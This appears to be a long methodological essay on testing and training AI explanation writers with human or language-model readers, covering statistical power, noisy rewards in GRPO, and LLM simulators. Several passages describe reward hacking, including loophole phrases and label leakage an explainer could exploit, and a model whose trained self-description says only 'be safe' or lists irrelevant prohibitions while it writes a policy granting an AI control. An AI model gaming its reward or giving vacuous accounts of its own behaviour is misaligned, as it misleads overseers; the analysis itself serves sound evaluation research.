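Most researchers analyse ratings as ordinary numbers, which further reduces statistical power. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, point out that the steps on a rating scale have an order but not necessarily equal sizes. For example, the difference between "very disfluent" and "disfluent" may be larger or smaller than the difference between "slightly disfluent" and "slightly fluent".

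Howcroft and Rieser compared this approach with an ordinal model, which estimates the boundaries between the steps. They simulated 100 experiments for each combination of sample size, variance and true difference. The ordinal model had about as much power with 50 items as the ordinary model had with 100. With 100 items and three ratings per text, the ordinary model usually had too little power to detect differences of a typical size.

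The comparison may favour the ordinal model somewhat, because the simulated ratings came from a model of the same kind. Real ratings might not fit it as well. This problem does not arise in a prediction test, where each answer is either right or wrong, unless the experimenter also collects ratings of confidence or satisfaction.

Howcroft and Rieser also recommend reducing noise through clear definitions, guidance and training. In one of their datasets, raters who received more detailed instructions agreed with each other more. Good instructions could also reduce differences between subjects in a prediction test, but they can't remove the randomness in each answer.

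Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) calculated how many people they needed for *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*. They studied topic models, programs that sort the vocabulary of a large collection of documents into groups of related words. In one task, crowdworkers saw five words from a group and a sixth that didn't belong, and had to pick out the sixth. Each answer was right or wrong, like a prediction, though a guess would be right only one time in six. In the other task, crowdworkers rated how closely the words in a group were related.

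They aimed for 90% power and found that both tasks needed at least fifteen crowdworkers per topic. By this standard, earlier studies with eight were too small. Their appendix gives a higher figure for the intruder task, twenty-five per topic. That figure comes from a simulation of two models with 50 topics each, in which one model had four fewer coherent topics than the other. The simulation assumed that crowdworkers would find the intruder 85% of the time in a coherent topic and guess in an incoherent one, so the models' average accuracy would differ by about 5.5 points. Twenty-five answers on each of 50 topics come to 1,250 per model, close to what the formula for separate groups gives for a gain of that size.

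All the surveys, including a pilot, cost $2,085 at a pay rate of $15 an hour. The model with the best automated score did better at the intruder task, but an older model got better ratings. Even a well-powered test can give an unclear answer if two reasonable measures of quality disagree.

Poor reporting makes it hard to learn from past experiments. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, says that human evaluations vary a lot and rarely produce replicable results because they are insufficiently documented. To plan a prediction test, an experimenter needs to know the variation between subjects, the variation between items and the share of discordant pairs. If earlier experimenters had published each subject's answer to each item, anyone could calculate all three.

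### Smaller differences during training

Fifteen or twenty-five crowdworkers per topic were enough for Hoyle and colleagues because they averaged over 50 topics. With fifteen answers, a single topic's score would have a standard error of about 13 points in the running example. Training needs a score for each explanation, and candidates written from the same prompt probably differ less than finished methods do, because they likely share much of their information.

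Suppose one explanation raises accuracy to 62% and another to 63%. Detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 36,800 answers for each explanation. Shu and colleagues' training run produced about 27,000 explanations. Scoring all of them this precisely would take about a billion answers and cost over $600 million.

With ten answers for each candidate, the better of the two scores higher only about 52% of the time, counting ties as half. If they differ by 5 points, the better one scores higher 59% of the time. Picking out the highest score also severely exaggerates a candidate's accuracy, even without a significance test. If eight candidates all have a true accuracy of 60%, the highest score will average about 81%, and training will reinforce that candidate most strongly.

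A learning algorithm can still use scores this noisy, so whether human scores can train an explainer depends on how much the explainer can learn from comparisons that are right 52% of the time and how many comparisons the experimenter can afford.

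## Feeding noisy human scores to a learning algorithm

Reinforcement learning can use comparisons that are right only 52% of the time, because training changes the explainer slightly after each batch of scores, and thousands of these changes add up. Training therefore requires a great many scores that are right on average, but no single score has to be statistically significant.

### Why noise averages out and bias doesn't

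Suppose half of the explainer's descriptions mention that the chatbot declines medical questions, and that mentioning it raises readers' accuracy by 2 points. The experimenter collects one answer for each of 20,000 descriptions. A single answer is almost useless for judging its description, but the 10,000 answers for descriptions that mention the rule average 2 points higher than the rest, with a standard error of only 0.7 points. Nobody has to test for this difference, because descriptions that mention the rule are rewarded slightly more often and training therefore reinforces mentioning it.

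GRPO, the algorithm that Shu and colleagues used, belongs to a family called policy-gradient methods. In the simplest version, each explanation *e* pushes the explainer's parameters by

(*r* − *b*) × ∇log π(*e*),

where *r* is the explanation's score, *b* is the average score of its group, and ∇log π(*e*) is the direction that makes the explainer more likely to write *e*. If chance adds an error to *r*, it adds the same error times ∇log π(*e*) to the push. When the error averages zero for every explanation, so does the extra push. The average update is then the same as with perfect scores, but single updates are more erratic, so the explainer has to take smaller steps and learn from more explanations.

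Unlike noise, bias does not shrink as more answers are collected. Suppose the chatbot complies with 70% of the test requests because the experimenter forgot to balance them. A description that says only "it nearly always complies" would score about 70%, a gain of 10 points over the running baseline. More answers would make the 70% estimate more precise, and training would move faster towards the useless description.

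### Reliability

Reliability measures how much of the variation in scores is worth learning from. It equals

*s*² / (*s*² + *v*/*k*),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the explanations' true accuracies, *v* is the variance of one answer and *k* is the number of answers per explanation. In the running case, *v* is 0.24. If *s* is 5 points, then *s*² is 0.0025, and a single answer has a reliability of 0.0025/0.2425, or about 0.01.

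| Answers per explanation | Standard error of the score | Reliability if *s* is 5 points | Reliability if *s* is 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 points | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 22 points | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 11 points | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 5 points | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 2 points | 0.81 | 0.40 |

Reliability reaches 0.5 at 96 answers when *s* is 5 points, and at 600 when *s* is 2. Multiplying the gap between an explanation's score and its group's average by the reliability gives the best guess of the true gap in quality. With 20 answers and an *s* of 5, an explanation that scores 10 points above its group's average is probably only about 1.7 points better than average.

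GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the measured scores, which includes the noise, so noisier scores make it reinforce a good explanation less. The strength of the reinforcement is proportional to the square root of reliability. An explanation whose true accuracy is 5 points above average would get an adjusted score of 1 if the scores had no noise. With 20 answers it gets about 0.4 on average, and with one answer about 0.1.

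These figures assume independent answers. If one subject gives all 20 answers for an explanation, reliability falls from 0.17 to 0.10, using the intraclass correlation of 0.05 assumed earlier.

The 5-point spread is also an assumption, and it can't be checked with a small pilot. An experimenter can estimate *s*² by subtracting *v*/*k* from the variance of the measured scores. But with 100 explanations and 20 answers each, if the true spread is 5 points, the estimated spread could easily be anywhere from zero to about 8 points. A useful estimate requires closer to 1,000 explanations.

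### What experiments with noisy rewards found

Most research on noisy rewards is about automatic checkers, such as programs that test whether code works. Its results are relevant to human scores because the learning algorithm receives only numbers and processes them the same way regardless of their source.

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, show how to learn from rewards that are sometimes flipped at random. They replace each observed reward with a surrogate whose average equals the true reward. In the running case, a description might count as good if its readers are right 65% of the time and bad if they are right 60% of the time, with a single answer as the reward. Their formula then turns a right answer into a reward of +8 and a wrong answer into −12. Good descriptions average 1 and bad ones average 0, but each individual reward is 8 or 12 times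 as large as the difference between those averages.

Wang and colleagues proved that Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each possible action, still finds the best strategy with surrogate rewards. Their upper bound on the number of samples needed grows by a factor of 1/*J*², where *J* is the probability that a good output earns the reward minus the probability that a bad one does. In this example *J* is 0.05, so the factor is 400. Their experiments used much less noise. On five Atari video games, the method raised average scores by 84.6% when 10% of rewards were wrong and by 80.8% when 30% were.

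Later papers adapted the correction to language models. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a checker accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of right ones, and corrected training gave results close to those of training with clean rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that a similar correction removes the bias exactly if the algorithm doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, and approximately if it does.

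This correction does little for human scores. The share of right answers is already an unbiased estimate of a description's accuracy, so it needs no correction unless something like chatbot use distorts the answers. If the distortion is the same for every description, the correction only shifts and rescales the scores, and GRPO's normalization cancels both changes.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO itself. In its mathematical model, the system improves when *J* is positive, drifts when *J* is zero and gets worse when *J* is negative. As long as *J* is positive, noisy rewards lead to the same final accuracy as clean ones but take longer. The speed of learning is proportional to *J* divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If half the descriptions are good, learning from single human answers starts out about 19 times slower than learning from a perfect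 reward.

Rad and colleagues also trained a small language model to write Python code with rewards of varying quality, and whether its accuracy rose or fell depended on the sign of *J*. But the claim of "the same final accuracy" assumes unlimited training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that the finished models in this experiment scored 14.6 to 16.0 when *J* was 0.3 and 20.8 with clean rewards.

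Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured such losses in more detail. They trained Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba, on short programming problems and randomly inverted a share of the rewards. Late in training, the average reward was 89.0% with no rewards inverted, within 1 point of that with up to 20% inverted, and about 2 points lower with 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. The interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. With 40% inverted, the share of problems solved on the first attempt peaked at 75.6% instead of 81.4%.

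Human scores are about as noisy as the worst of these settings. If the experimenter collects 20 answers per description and gives the reward when at least 13 are right, a description with a true accuracy of 65% receives it 60% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 60% receives it 42% of the time. This is equivalent to using a checker that gives the wrong verdict on about 41% of outputs. With only one answer per description, the equivalent error rate is 47.5%.

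Chance in human answers mostly affects each output's score independently, and this type of noise may do more harm than the type in Plesner and colleagues' main experiment, which inverted all the rewards in a group together. When the researchers inverted each output's reward independently at a rate of 10%, the best result was 86.4%, compared with 89.1% for whole groups, though they ran the independent version only twice.

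The choice of model may also make noise look less harmful than it is. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and some Qwen models improve even with meaningless rewards. In one experiment they describe, random rewards raised the mathematics score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. In another, Qwen2.5-7B learned almost normally when the rewards for 40% of questions were inverted, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. On this evidence, an explainer could plausibly learn well from 20 human answers per description, but a simulation with the intended model and realistic noise is needed before relying on that.

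The review's main conclusion is that errors the system can learn to trigger do much more damage than random ones. In a controlled arithmetic task, a checker that wrongly accepted any output containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar false reward appeared only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. A model trained with a language-model judge that was biased toward certain openings wrote "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs.

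For human scores, the equivalent loophole is any sentence that reliably improves test results without describing the target model. "It nearly always complies" is one when the items are unbalanced, and an explainer would find it quickly because it is short and plausible. It seems wise to spend on removing these loopholes before paying for more answers.

### More explanations or more answers each

With a fixed number of answers, an experimenter can test many explanations roughly or a few precisely. For policy-gradient updates, many is better. If the budget is *B* answers, there are *B*/*k* explanations, and each contributes a variance proportional to *s*² + *v*/*k*. The variance of the average update is then proportional to

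(*ks*² + *v*) / *B*,

which is smallest when *k* is 1. It rises slowly at first, because *v* is 96 times as large as *s*². For the same reason, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating for each of *n* documents ranks systems more consistently than two ratings for each of *n*/2.

Picking the best candidate from a fixed set, often called best-of-n, takes more answers per explanation because the experimenter must identify a single winner, and errors in its score don't cancel out against errors in other scores. The table divides 1,000 answers in different ways, with *s* at 5 points. The third column gives the precision of a gradient update relative to one answer per explanation. The last column shows how far the top scorer's true accuracy is expected to exceed the average.

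| Explanations | Answers each | Relative precision of an update | True lead of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 100% | 0.4 points |
| 100 | 10 | 92% | 3.4 points |
| 50 | 20 | 84% | 4.4 points |
| 20 | 50 | 66% | 5.4 points |
| 10 | 100 | 49% | 5.4 points |
| 5 | 200 | 33% | 4.7 points |

Picking a winner works best with between 10 and 20 candidates. With 10, the winner's measured lead averages about 11 points, but half of that is luck, so anyone who wants to report the winner's accuracy has to test it again on new subjects.

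Reading time makes one answer per explanation less attractive than the table suggests. If a subject needs *R* seconds to read an explanation and *c* seconds per item, and each explanation gets one reader, the most efficient number of answers is

*k* = √[(*R*/*c*) × (1 − ρ)*v* / (*s*² + ρ*v*)].

With a minute of reading, 30 seconds per item and ρ at 0.05, this gives about 6 answers, or about 18 with 10 minutes of preparation. In both cases, each explanation should have only one reader, so that the money buys more explanations.

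GRPO also needs several explanations per group, however many answers each one receives. A group whose scores are all equal provides no learning signal. If each score is a single answer, that happens in about 16% of groups of four but under 2% of groups of eight. In small groups, the average and standard deviation that GRPO uses are also noisy estimates, as *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) points out. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that the noise in a prompt's contribution to the update shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of outputs sampled for it.

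Some recent methods give more samples to some prompts than to others. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026), for example, treats variation among a question's rewards as a sign that the question is useful for training. This would be misleading with human scores, because at 20 answers per explanation, about 83% of the variation within a group is due to chance. The experimenter would have to subtract the chance variation before deciding which questions should get more subjects.

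*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the closest experiment with a machine in the reader's place. A language model wrote reasoning for programming problems, and a second, fixed model wrote the code. Part of the reward was the uplift, which is how much more often the second model succeeded with the reasoning than without it. The researchers estimated each uplift from one, three or five pairs of attempts. Three pairs worked best, averaging 54.9% on four sets of problems, compared with 53.8% for one pair and 53.2% for five. A reward based only on whether the code worked averaged 52.3%.

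The paper's explanation for the poor result with five pairs is that averaging weakens the contrast between pieces of reasoning. This is hard to believe, because averaging more attempts reduces noise without changing the true differences. Chance differences between training runs seem a more likely explanation. Very rough scores were enough for training to make progress, which is the more useful result.

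### What a whole run costs

Suppose a training run produces 100,000 explanations and collects 20 answers for each at 45 seconds per answer. That is 2 million answers and 25,000 hours of work, which costs $375,000 at $15 an hour. The fee Prolific charges companies raises the cost to about $536,000. If the experimenter has to discard and replace a tenth of the answers, the total is close to $600,000.

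The 45-second average includes preparation time spread over a 40-item session. If each description instead gets one reader, who prepares for 10 minutes and answers 20 items, the average rises to 60 seconds and the pay to $500,000. A run the size of Shu and colleagues', with 27,000 explanations, would cost about $102,000 before fees.

In principle, two million answers could be enough to detect that a feature present in half the descriptions adds a quarter of a point to the score. But the explainer has to learn about many features at once, and its descriptions change as it learns, so answers from early in the run are little help in judging the descriptions it writes at the end. The experimenter also has to pay for the whole run again after finding a loophole in the test or choosing a bad training setting.

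### Answers that arrive late

A program can score an explanation in seconds, while people may take hours or days. GRPO is meant to learn from explanations that the current version of the explainer wrote. If the explainer keeps training while subjects work, their answers will be used to score explanations from an earlier version, including mistakes the explainer may no longer make.

The simplest solution is to wait for the human scores before each update. Suppose each update uses 64 prompts with eight explanations each and 20 answers per explanation. That is 10,240 answers, or 128 hours of work, which 100 people could finish in under an hour and a half. If recruiting and checking subjects takes a day per update, a run of about 195 updates would last six and a half months.

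Larger batches mean fewer waits, but also fewer updates to the explainer. A compromise is to train the explainer on one batch of answers while subjects read the next batch of explanations. The scores are then only one update old. Mixing data in this way is common, and *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes updates that combine outputs from earlier batches with new ones.

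GRPO partly corrects for old data. It multiplies each adjusted score by the ratio of the text's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote it (*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, 2026). To prevent extreme steps, it limits the effect of ratios outside a narrow range, often 0.8 to 1.2. A well-scored text no longer affects the update once its ratio passes the upper limit.

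Long explanations reach that limit quickly if the ratio covers the whole text. If each of 100 words has become 1% more probable, the ratio is 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. The experimenter would then have paid for answers that the algorithm does not use. Shu and colleagues avoided the delay by rewarding explanations with a model trained on recorded human answers.

### A search guided by human tests

In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage and colleagues used human tests directly as the objective. They wanted decision trees that were accurate and easy for people to follow. A decision tree classifies something through a series of simple questions, and each tree served as its own explanation. Subjects saw the tree and a list of features, such as those of a mushroom, and worked out the tree's prediction. The score was the average time they took, and shorter was better.

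The method starts with what a computer can easily check and leaves what requires people for later. The researchers first trained 500 trees per dataset and kept only those above an accuracy threshold, which was 95% for classifying mushrooms as edible or poisonous and 80% for predicting incomes from census data. They then searched the remaining trees for the one that people could use fastest.

A Gaussian process chose which tree to test next. This is a statistical model that predicts the score of an untested option from the scores of similar ones and also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Two trees counted as similar if they relied on the same features to a similar degree. At each step, the researchers tested the tree with the lowest value of

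predicted time − uncertainty,

where the uncertainty is one standard deviation. The rule favours trees that are probably fast, but also trees unlike any tested so far, which might turn out to be fast. Choosing tests in this way is called Bayesian optimisation.

Before involving people, the researchers simulated the search with four computed measures in place of human response times: the number of nodes in the tree, the number of features it used, the average length of a path through it, and the average number of different features on a path. They ran 100 searches of 10 steps for each measure and found better trees than random choice did. In the simulations, optimising the wrong measure could rank the truly best tree very low, and computing the right measure on a few data points worked better than computing a wrong one precisely. This is the best argument for using noisy human scores instead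 of a precise proxy.

Lage and colleagues first planned to use crowdworkers. In a pilot on Amazon Mechanical Turk, they paid $2 for a 16-question quiz and kept 33 responses for one tree and 24 for another with longer paths. The average times were 31.6 and 30.9 seconds, with standard errors of 3.0 and 2.3. With so much variation, they could have reliably detected only a difference of more than 10 seconds. A complete search with samples of this size would have cost about $1,000, which they judged a poor use of money because subjects varied so much.

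The researchers turned to machine learning graduate students and postdocs, who took every quiz in a search. Seven people answered questions about the census trees and nine about the mushroom trees. Each person answered eight questions on each of ten trees, so the two searches used only about 560 and 720 answers. Having the same people judge every tree kept most of the differences between them from affecting the comparison. Accuracy was above 85% throughout, so the trees differed mainly in how quickly people answered.

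Average times fell during the searches and ended close to those for the trees that scored best on the computed measures. The algorithm had no access to these measures, but the mushroom search ended with a tree that had few nodes and short paths, and the census search ended with one that had few features. The differences in time were not statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to the small number of subjects.

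Practice may also explain part of the fall in times. To check this, the researchers had one person take the same quiz ten times, and that person became about 2 seconds faster. They concluded that the effect of practice was small compared with the improvements they saw. But one person's result doesn't show how much nine others would improve, and returning to the first tree occasionally during the search would have tested this directly.

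Human tests can also guide training less directly. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage and colleagues measured which properties of a set of rules make it hard to use, so that a designer could penalise those properties automatically. Newly defined concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did, across two domains and three kinds of task. This approach needs human answers only once. However, the tree searches favoured different properties on the two datasets, so the properties worth penalising may depend on the dataset.

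### Methods that need fewer answers

Bayesian optimisation suits choices with few options and a sensible measure of similarity between them. An experimenter could use it to choose the length and format of descriptions, the instructions to the explainer, or which of several checkpoints to release. It is poorly suited to training the explainer, which has billions of parameters. Similarity is also harder to define between texts than between decision trees, because two descriptions of the chatbot can differ by a single "not" and mean opposite things.

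Bandit algorithms use the results so far to choose which option to test next. One simple version collects 20 human answers on each of 16 descriptions, drops the lower-scoring half, collects 40 more on each of the remaining eight, and continues until one is left. Few answers go to the weakest descriptions. But the method relies on testing the same descriptions repeatedly, and an explainer in training writes new ones at every step.

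An experimenter can convert prediction scores into preference pairs, which record only which of two explanations did better. Some training methods can learn from a stored collection of pairs, which makes delay less of a problem. However, the pairs are noisy. With 20 answers per explanation, an explanation that is truly 5 points better wins about 63% of the time. Pairs also don't include the size of the difference, so a lead of one answer counts as much as a lead of ten.

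Best-of-n is the cheapest method. At 62 cents per independent answer, testing 10 descriptions with 100 answers each costs $620 and yields a winner about 5 points better than average, if the spread is 5 points. For a single description of one chatbot that thousands of people will read, this is probably a better use of human answers than training. Training is worthwhile only if the explainer will later write many explanations that are too expensive to test. In that case, training needs so many answers that any cheaper substitute for human subjects is worth investigating.

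## Language models as substitute subjects

The cheapest substitute for a human subject is an LLM simulator, a language model that reads the explanation and the item and predicts what the target model will do. It gets roughly the same instructions as a person and no training on human answers. It retains nothing between items, so practice and fatigue don't affect its predictions. It can answer hundreds of items per explanation, which removes almost all of the noise that dominates human scores. The remaining error is bias, since an explanation that helps a language model may not help a person.

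Early checks were encouraging. In 2023, Chen and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people about what to infer from explanations roughly as well as people agreed with each other, and they used GPT-4 in place of human readers. Mills and colleagues, also in 2023, had a language model make the predictions in the ALMANACS benchmark. They included a human check but presented the benchmark as a complement to human tests, not a replacement. But Chen and colleagues ran their test only with explanations. That agreement doesn't show that explanations help people and language models equally, because a model might have predicted just as well without the explanation.

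### The same test for people and simulators

Hong and Roth ran both conditions with both kinds of predictor. Their 28 volunteers were students. Most used language models heavily, but only two knew explainable AI in depth. GPT-4's explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy at predicting its answers to follow-up questions by only 2 points, but raised their confidence much more.

The gain in accuracy is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If each condition had 700 independent answers, the 95% interval runs from about −3 to +7 points, and the p-value is 0.44. The study may have had only 350 answers per condition, because Hong and Roth count 100 questions for each of seven types but selected 50 starting questions and wrote one follow-up of each type for each of them. In that case, the interval runs from −5 to +9 points. The same people answered before and after the explanation, so a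 paired analysis could be more precise. Even with 700 pairs, the gain would be significant only if fewer than about 7% of answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

The volunteers' written reasons help to explain the small gain. Volunteers did well when the explanation stated a rule that also settled the follow-up question. When the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't mentioned, they had to guess. Some explanations led people away from a correct first guess. One volunteer read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

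The two LLM simulators, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1, seemed to gain far more than the volunteers, about 31 and 15 points on average. These averages cover explanations from three models, whereas the volunteers saw only GPT-4's. For GPT-4's explanations alone, GPT-3.5 Turbo gained about 30 points and GPT-4.1 about 16 to 19.

Even this comparison is unfair, because the simulators could decline to guess and the researchers counted each refusal as wrong, while the volunteers had to answer every question. GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of questions that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered from about 52% to 85%, and much of the gain in its score came from answering more questions. The gains in the table are recalculated from Hong and Roth's published figures. The ranges cover two kinds of explanation, step-by-step reasoning and justifications that GPT-4 wrote after answering.

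| Simulator | Refusals count as wrong | A coin toss replaces each refusal | Answered questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +30 points | +13 to +16 points | +1 to +3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | +16 to +19 points | +7 to +10 points | +2 to +3 points |

The middle column most closely matches what the volunteers did. The last column is probably too low, because the simulators also attempted harder questions once they had explanations. All the figures are approximate because a few published entries can't be right (some accuracies are higher than the share of questions answered). The simulators probably gained more than the volunteers, but the difference is much smaller than in the headline numbers, and GPT-4.1's gain is close to the upper end of the human interval.

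The models and the volunteers agreed poorly on individual questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same answer as the volunteers 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them, and GPT-4.1 did so about 57% of the time in both conditions. When GPT-3.5 Turbo answered a question about GPT-4, it was right roughly 85% of the time. If its mistakes had been unrelated to the volunteers' mistakes, they would still have agreed on 58% to 60% of questions. On these figures, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers gave almost no information about which questions people would get wrong.

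An explainer trained on the score in the first column would learn to make the simulator answer rather than decline. Confident, specific-sounding text might be enough, and the volunteers' higher confidence suggests that it would work on people too, without making them much more accurate. Forcing the simulator to answer every item, as human subjects must, removes this incentive.

### Solving the task without the explanation

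A simulator may also ignore the explanation. Poché and colleagues tested for this by repeating and extending ConSim, an automated 2025 test by some of the same researchers. The target models are classifiers that, for example, sort film reviews by sentiment or biographies by occupation. The simulator can study 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, with or without explanations, and then predicts the outputs on 20 new texts. As in Hase and Bansal's test, the classifier is right on half the items, so a simulator that always gave the true category would score 0.5.

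Some simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets when given only a task description and the category names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. A score of 0.7 means that the simulator reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same ambiguous texts misled both. On one set of film reviews, the simulators classified the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's answers. With the same information, they gave the true sentiment more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier on only about half of the reviews.

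Adding explanations changed the scores little. For three of the four simulators, explanations based on concepts inside the classifier usually raised the score by one to three points. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, scored lower with explanations than without. Telling the simulator to imitate a classifier, even when its own answer differed, generally lowered scores.

An explanation's content could have little effect on its score. In one comparison, the classifier had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One explanation method associated the dentist category with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth". The leading concept from another method was a list of academic words that supposedly counted against the category. Both methods had an average score of 0.712.

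An explainer trained on such a score would learn very slowly, because good and bad explanations earn nearly the same reward. GRPO's normalization would make this worse by magnifying the small differences that remain. The explainer would also earn nothing extra for describing behavior the simulator can already predict. Current language models can predict fairly well which requests chatbots usually decline, so a description could omit the usual cases without losing reward, even though a person who rarely uses chatbots might need them.

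Some explanations raise the score by helping the simulator do the task. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, GPT-5-mini predicted how three small models would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Step-by-step reasoning from the target model raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 points, but reasoning from a different model gave most of this benefit. Llama-3's reasoning added 24 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama-3's answers, and an average of 18 when it predicted the other two models' answers. About three-quarters of the gain therefore seems to come from information about the passage and the question, with the rest specific to Llama-3. An explainer rewarded for the whole gain would learn to write helpful notes on the passage and the question, even if they revealed little about the target model.

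A simple correction is to score each explanation a second time on a different target model that faces the same items, and reward only the difference between the two scores. This would also remove credit for behaviour that the two models share, so it suits cases where readers want to know what is unusual about one model.

### Hiding the category names

ConSim replaces the category names with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1" to stop simulators from doing the task themselves. Without examples or explanations, the simulator then has to guess. Poché and colleagues found that with the names hidden, an explanation can raise scores just by revealing them. They wrote a deliberately useless explanation that gave only the real name of each category, for instance that Class_0 means "surgeon". It scored about 2 points higher than the best real explanation method and about 14 points higher than no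 explanation when the names were hidden, but added only 0.2 points when they were visible.

The useless explanation gives the meanings of the labels but contains nothing about how the classifier behaves. The simulator can use those meanings to classify the texts by itself. Removing the category names from the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because "operating theatre" identifies a surgeon almost as well as the word "surgeon" does.

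Suppose an experimenter asks whether the chatbot will do "A" or "B" without saying which one means "decline". An explainer would soon learn to write "B is for harmful requests", a form of the answer leakage that also affects human tests. The simulator would then predict the chatbot's choices using its own judgment of which requests are harmful, and the description would earn a high reward for any chatbot with ordinary rules.

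The same study suggests including a label-leaking explanation as a baseline, over-sampling the target model's mistakes, and choosing items that the simulator can't solve from general knowledge. Explanations helped most clearly when the categories were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. For the chatbot, this means testing on requests where it behaves differently from most chatbots.

Poché and colleagues tested simulators with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, which are far weaker than the best current models. A stronger simulator would probably follow explanations better, but it would also be better at the underlying task, so we can't tell from these results whether it would rely less on the shortcut.

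### Exaggerated effects

Even a simulator that reads explanations carefully may respond to them more strongly than people do. The best evidence comes from social science studies that simulate their participants. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and had them complete surveys, economic games and five published experiments. The current version of the study simulates each person with Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September 2026.

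Given only a person's demographic details, the model predicted their survey answers with 60.4% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always choosing the most common answer. With the interview and other survey answers, its accuracy rose to 72.8%. Participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time after two weeks.

The simulations based on demographics also exaggerated the effects of the experiments. Adding the interviews and surveys removed about 46% of the exaggeration, with an interval from 27% to 73%. Park and colleagues found two other distortions that matter for a prediction test: simulated people varied too little, and they behaved more rationally than real people in economic games. Adding the interviews and surveys roughly halved the shortfall in variation but didn't reliably reduce the excess rationality.

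If simulated subjects exaggerate an effect, a power analysis based on their answers will give too small a sample. In the running case, suppose an explanation has a true gain of 5 points but a pilot with simulated subjects shows 10. The experimenter will plan for 350 answers per arm when the test needs 1,470, and will have only a 28% chance of detecting the gain. If better simulations removed 46% of the exaggeration, the pilot would show 7.7 points and the experimenter would plan for about 610 answers per arm, still less than half of what the test needs. If the simulated subjects are also too much alike, the planned sample will be even smaller, because the design effect will look smaller than it is.

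In training, it is harmless for the simulator to exaggerate the benefit of every explanation equally, because GRPO's normalization cancels the exaggeration. It is a problem when the simulator exaggerates the benefit of some explanations more than others. A simulator can apply a description with nine conditions and four exceptions to every item without forgetting any, while a person may remember three of the conditions. An explainer trained only on the simulator's predictions will therefore tend to add conditions as long as each one improves those predictions slightly, even after human readers have begun to do worse.

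### Training on a language model's verdicts

Self-CTRL, the method of Pres and colleagues, uses a language model's verdicts as the training reward, in a setup close to a prediction test. The target model writes a rule about how it handles some category of requests and separately responds to a request from that category. A jury made up of copies of a language model, each instructed to reason from a different ethical theory, then decides whether the response complies with the rule. The reward is the share of jurors who say yes. The idea is that jurors will disagree over a vague rule but not a precise one.

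An LLM simulator appears only in the evaluation. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 400 requests close to the border between harmful and harmless, and predicted with and without the rule whether the target model would refuse each one. The researchers report the gain as a share of the largest possible gain,

(accuracy with the rule − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

When they trained only the explanations, this score rose from −0.09 to 0.81. With a 60% baseline, accuracy would rise from about 56% to about 92%. The improvement is encouraging because Gemini had no part in the training reward. A full training run took only about a day on a single graphics processor.

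Pres and colleagues found that without safeguards, the model often ended up reporting that it followed the principle "be safe" in every situation. This was arguably true by its own standard of safety, but useless to anyone trying to predict its behavior. They countered this with the jury, extra rewards and a prompt that required the model to name what it would and wouldn't generate.

Some rules still look odd after explanation training. One request was for a company policy that gave an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritize. The original model wrote the policy, although its rule for requests about its own capabilities and human control over AI was supposed to limit what it would write. After training, the rule for the same category prohibited giving instructions for hacking credit cards, describing suicide methods and explaining how to injure people. The model still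 wrote the policy, and the jury gave the pair a perfect score because the response broke none of those prohibitions.

A reader might infer from this rule that the model will write almost anything else, and would then predict correctly. But a reader might also see that the rule has nothing to do with AI control and learn nothing from it. Unlike a jury that checks for violations, a prediction test can distinguish these cases. The choice of requests also matters. Qwen3-8B complied with nearly everything, so the training requests produced no refusals for its rules to explain, and a vague rule could score as well as a specific one.

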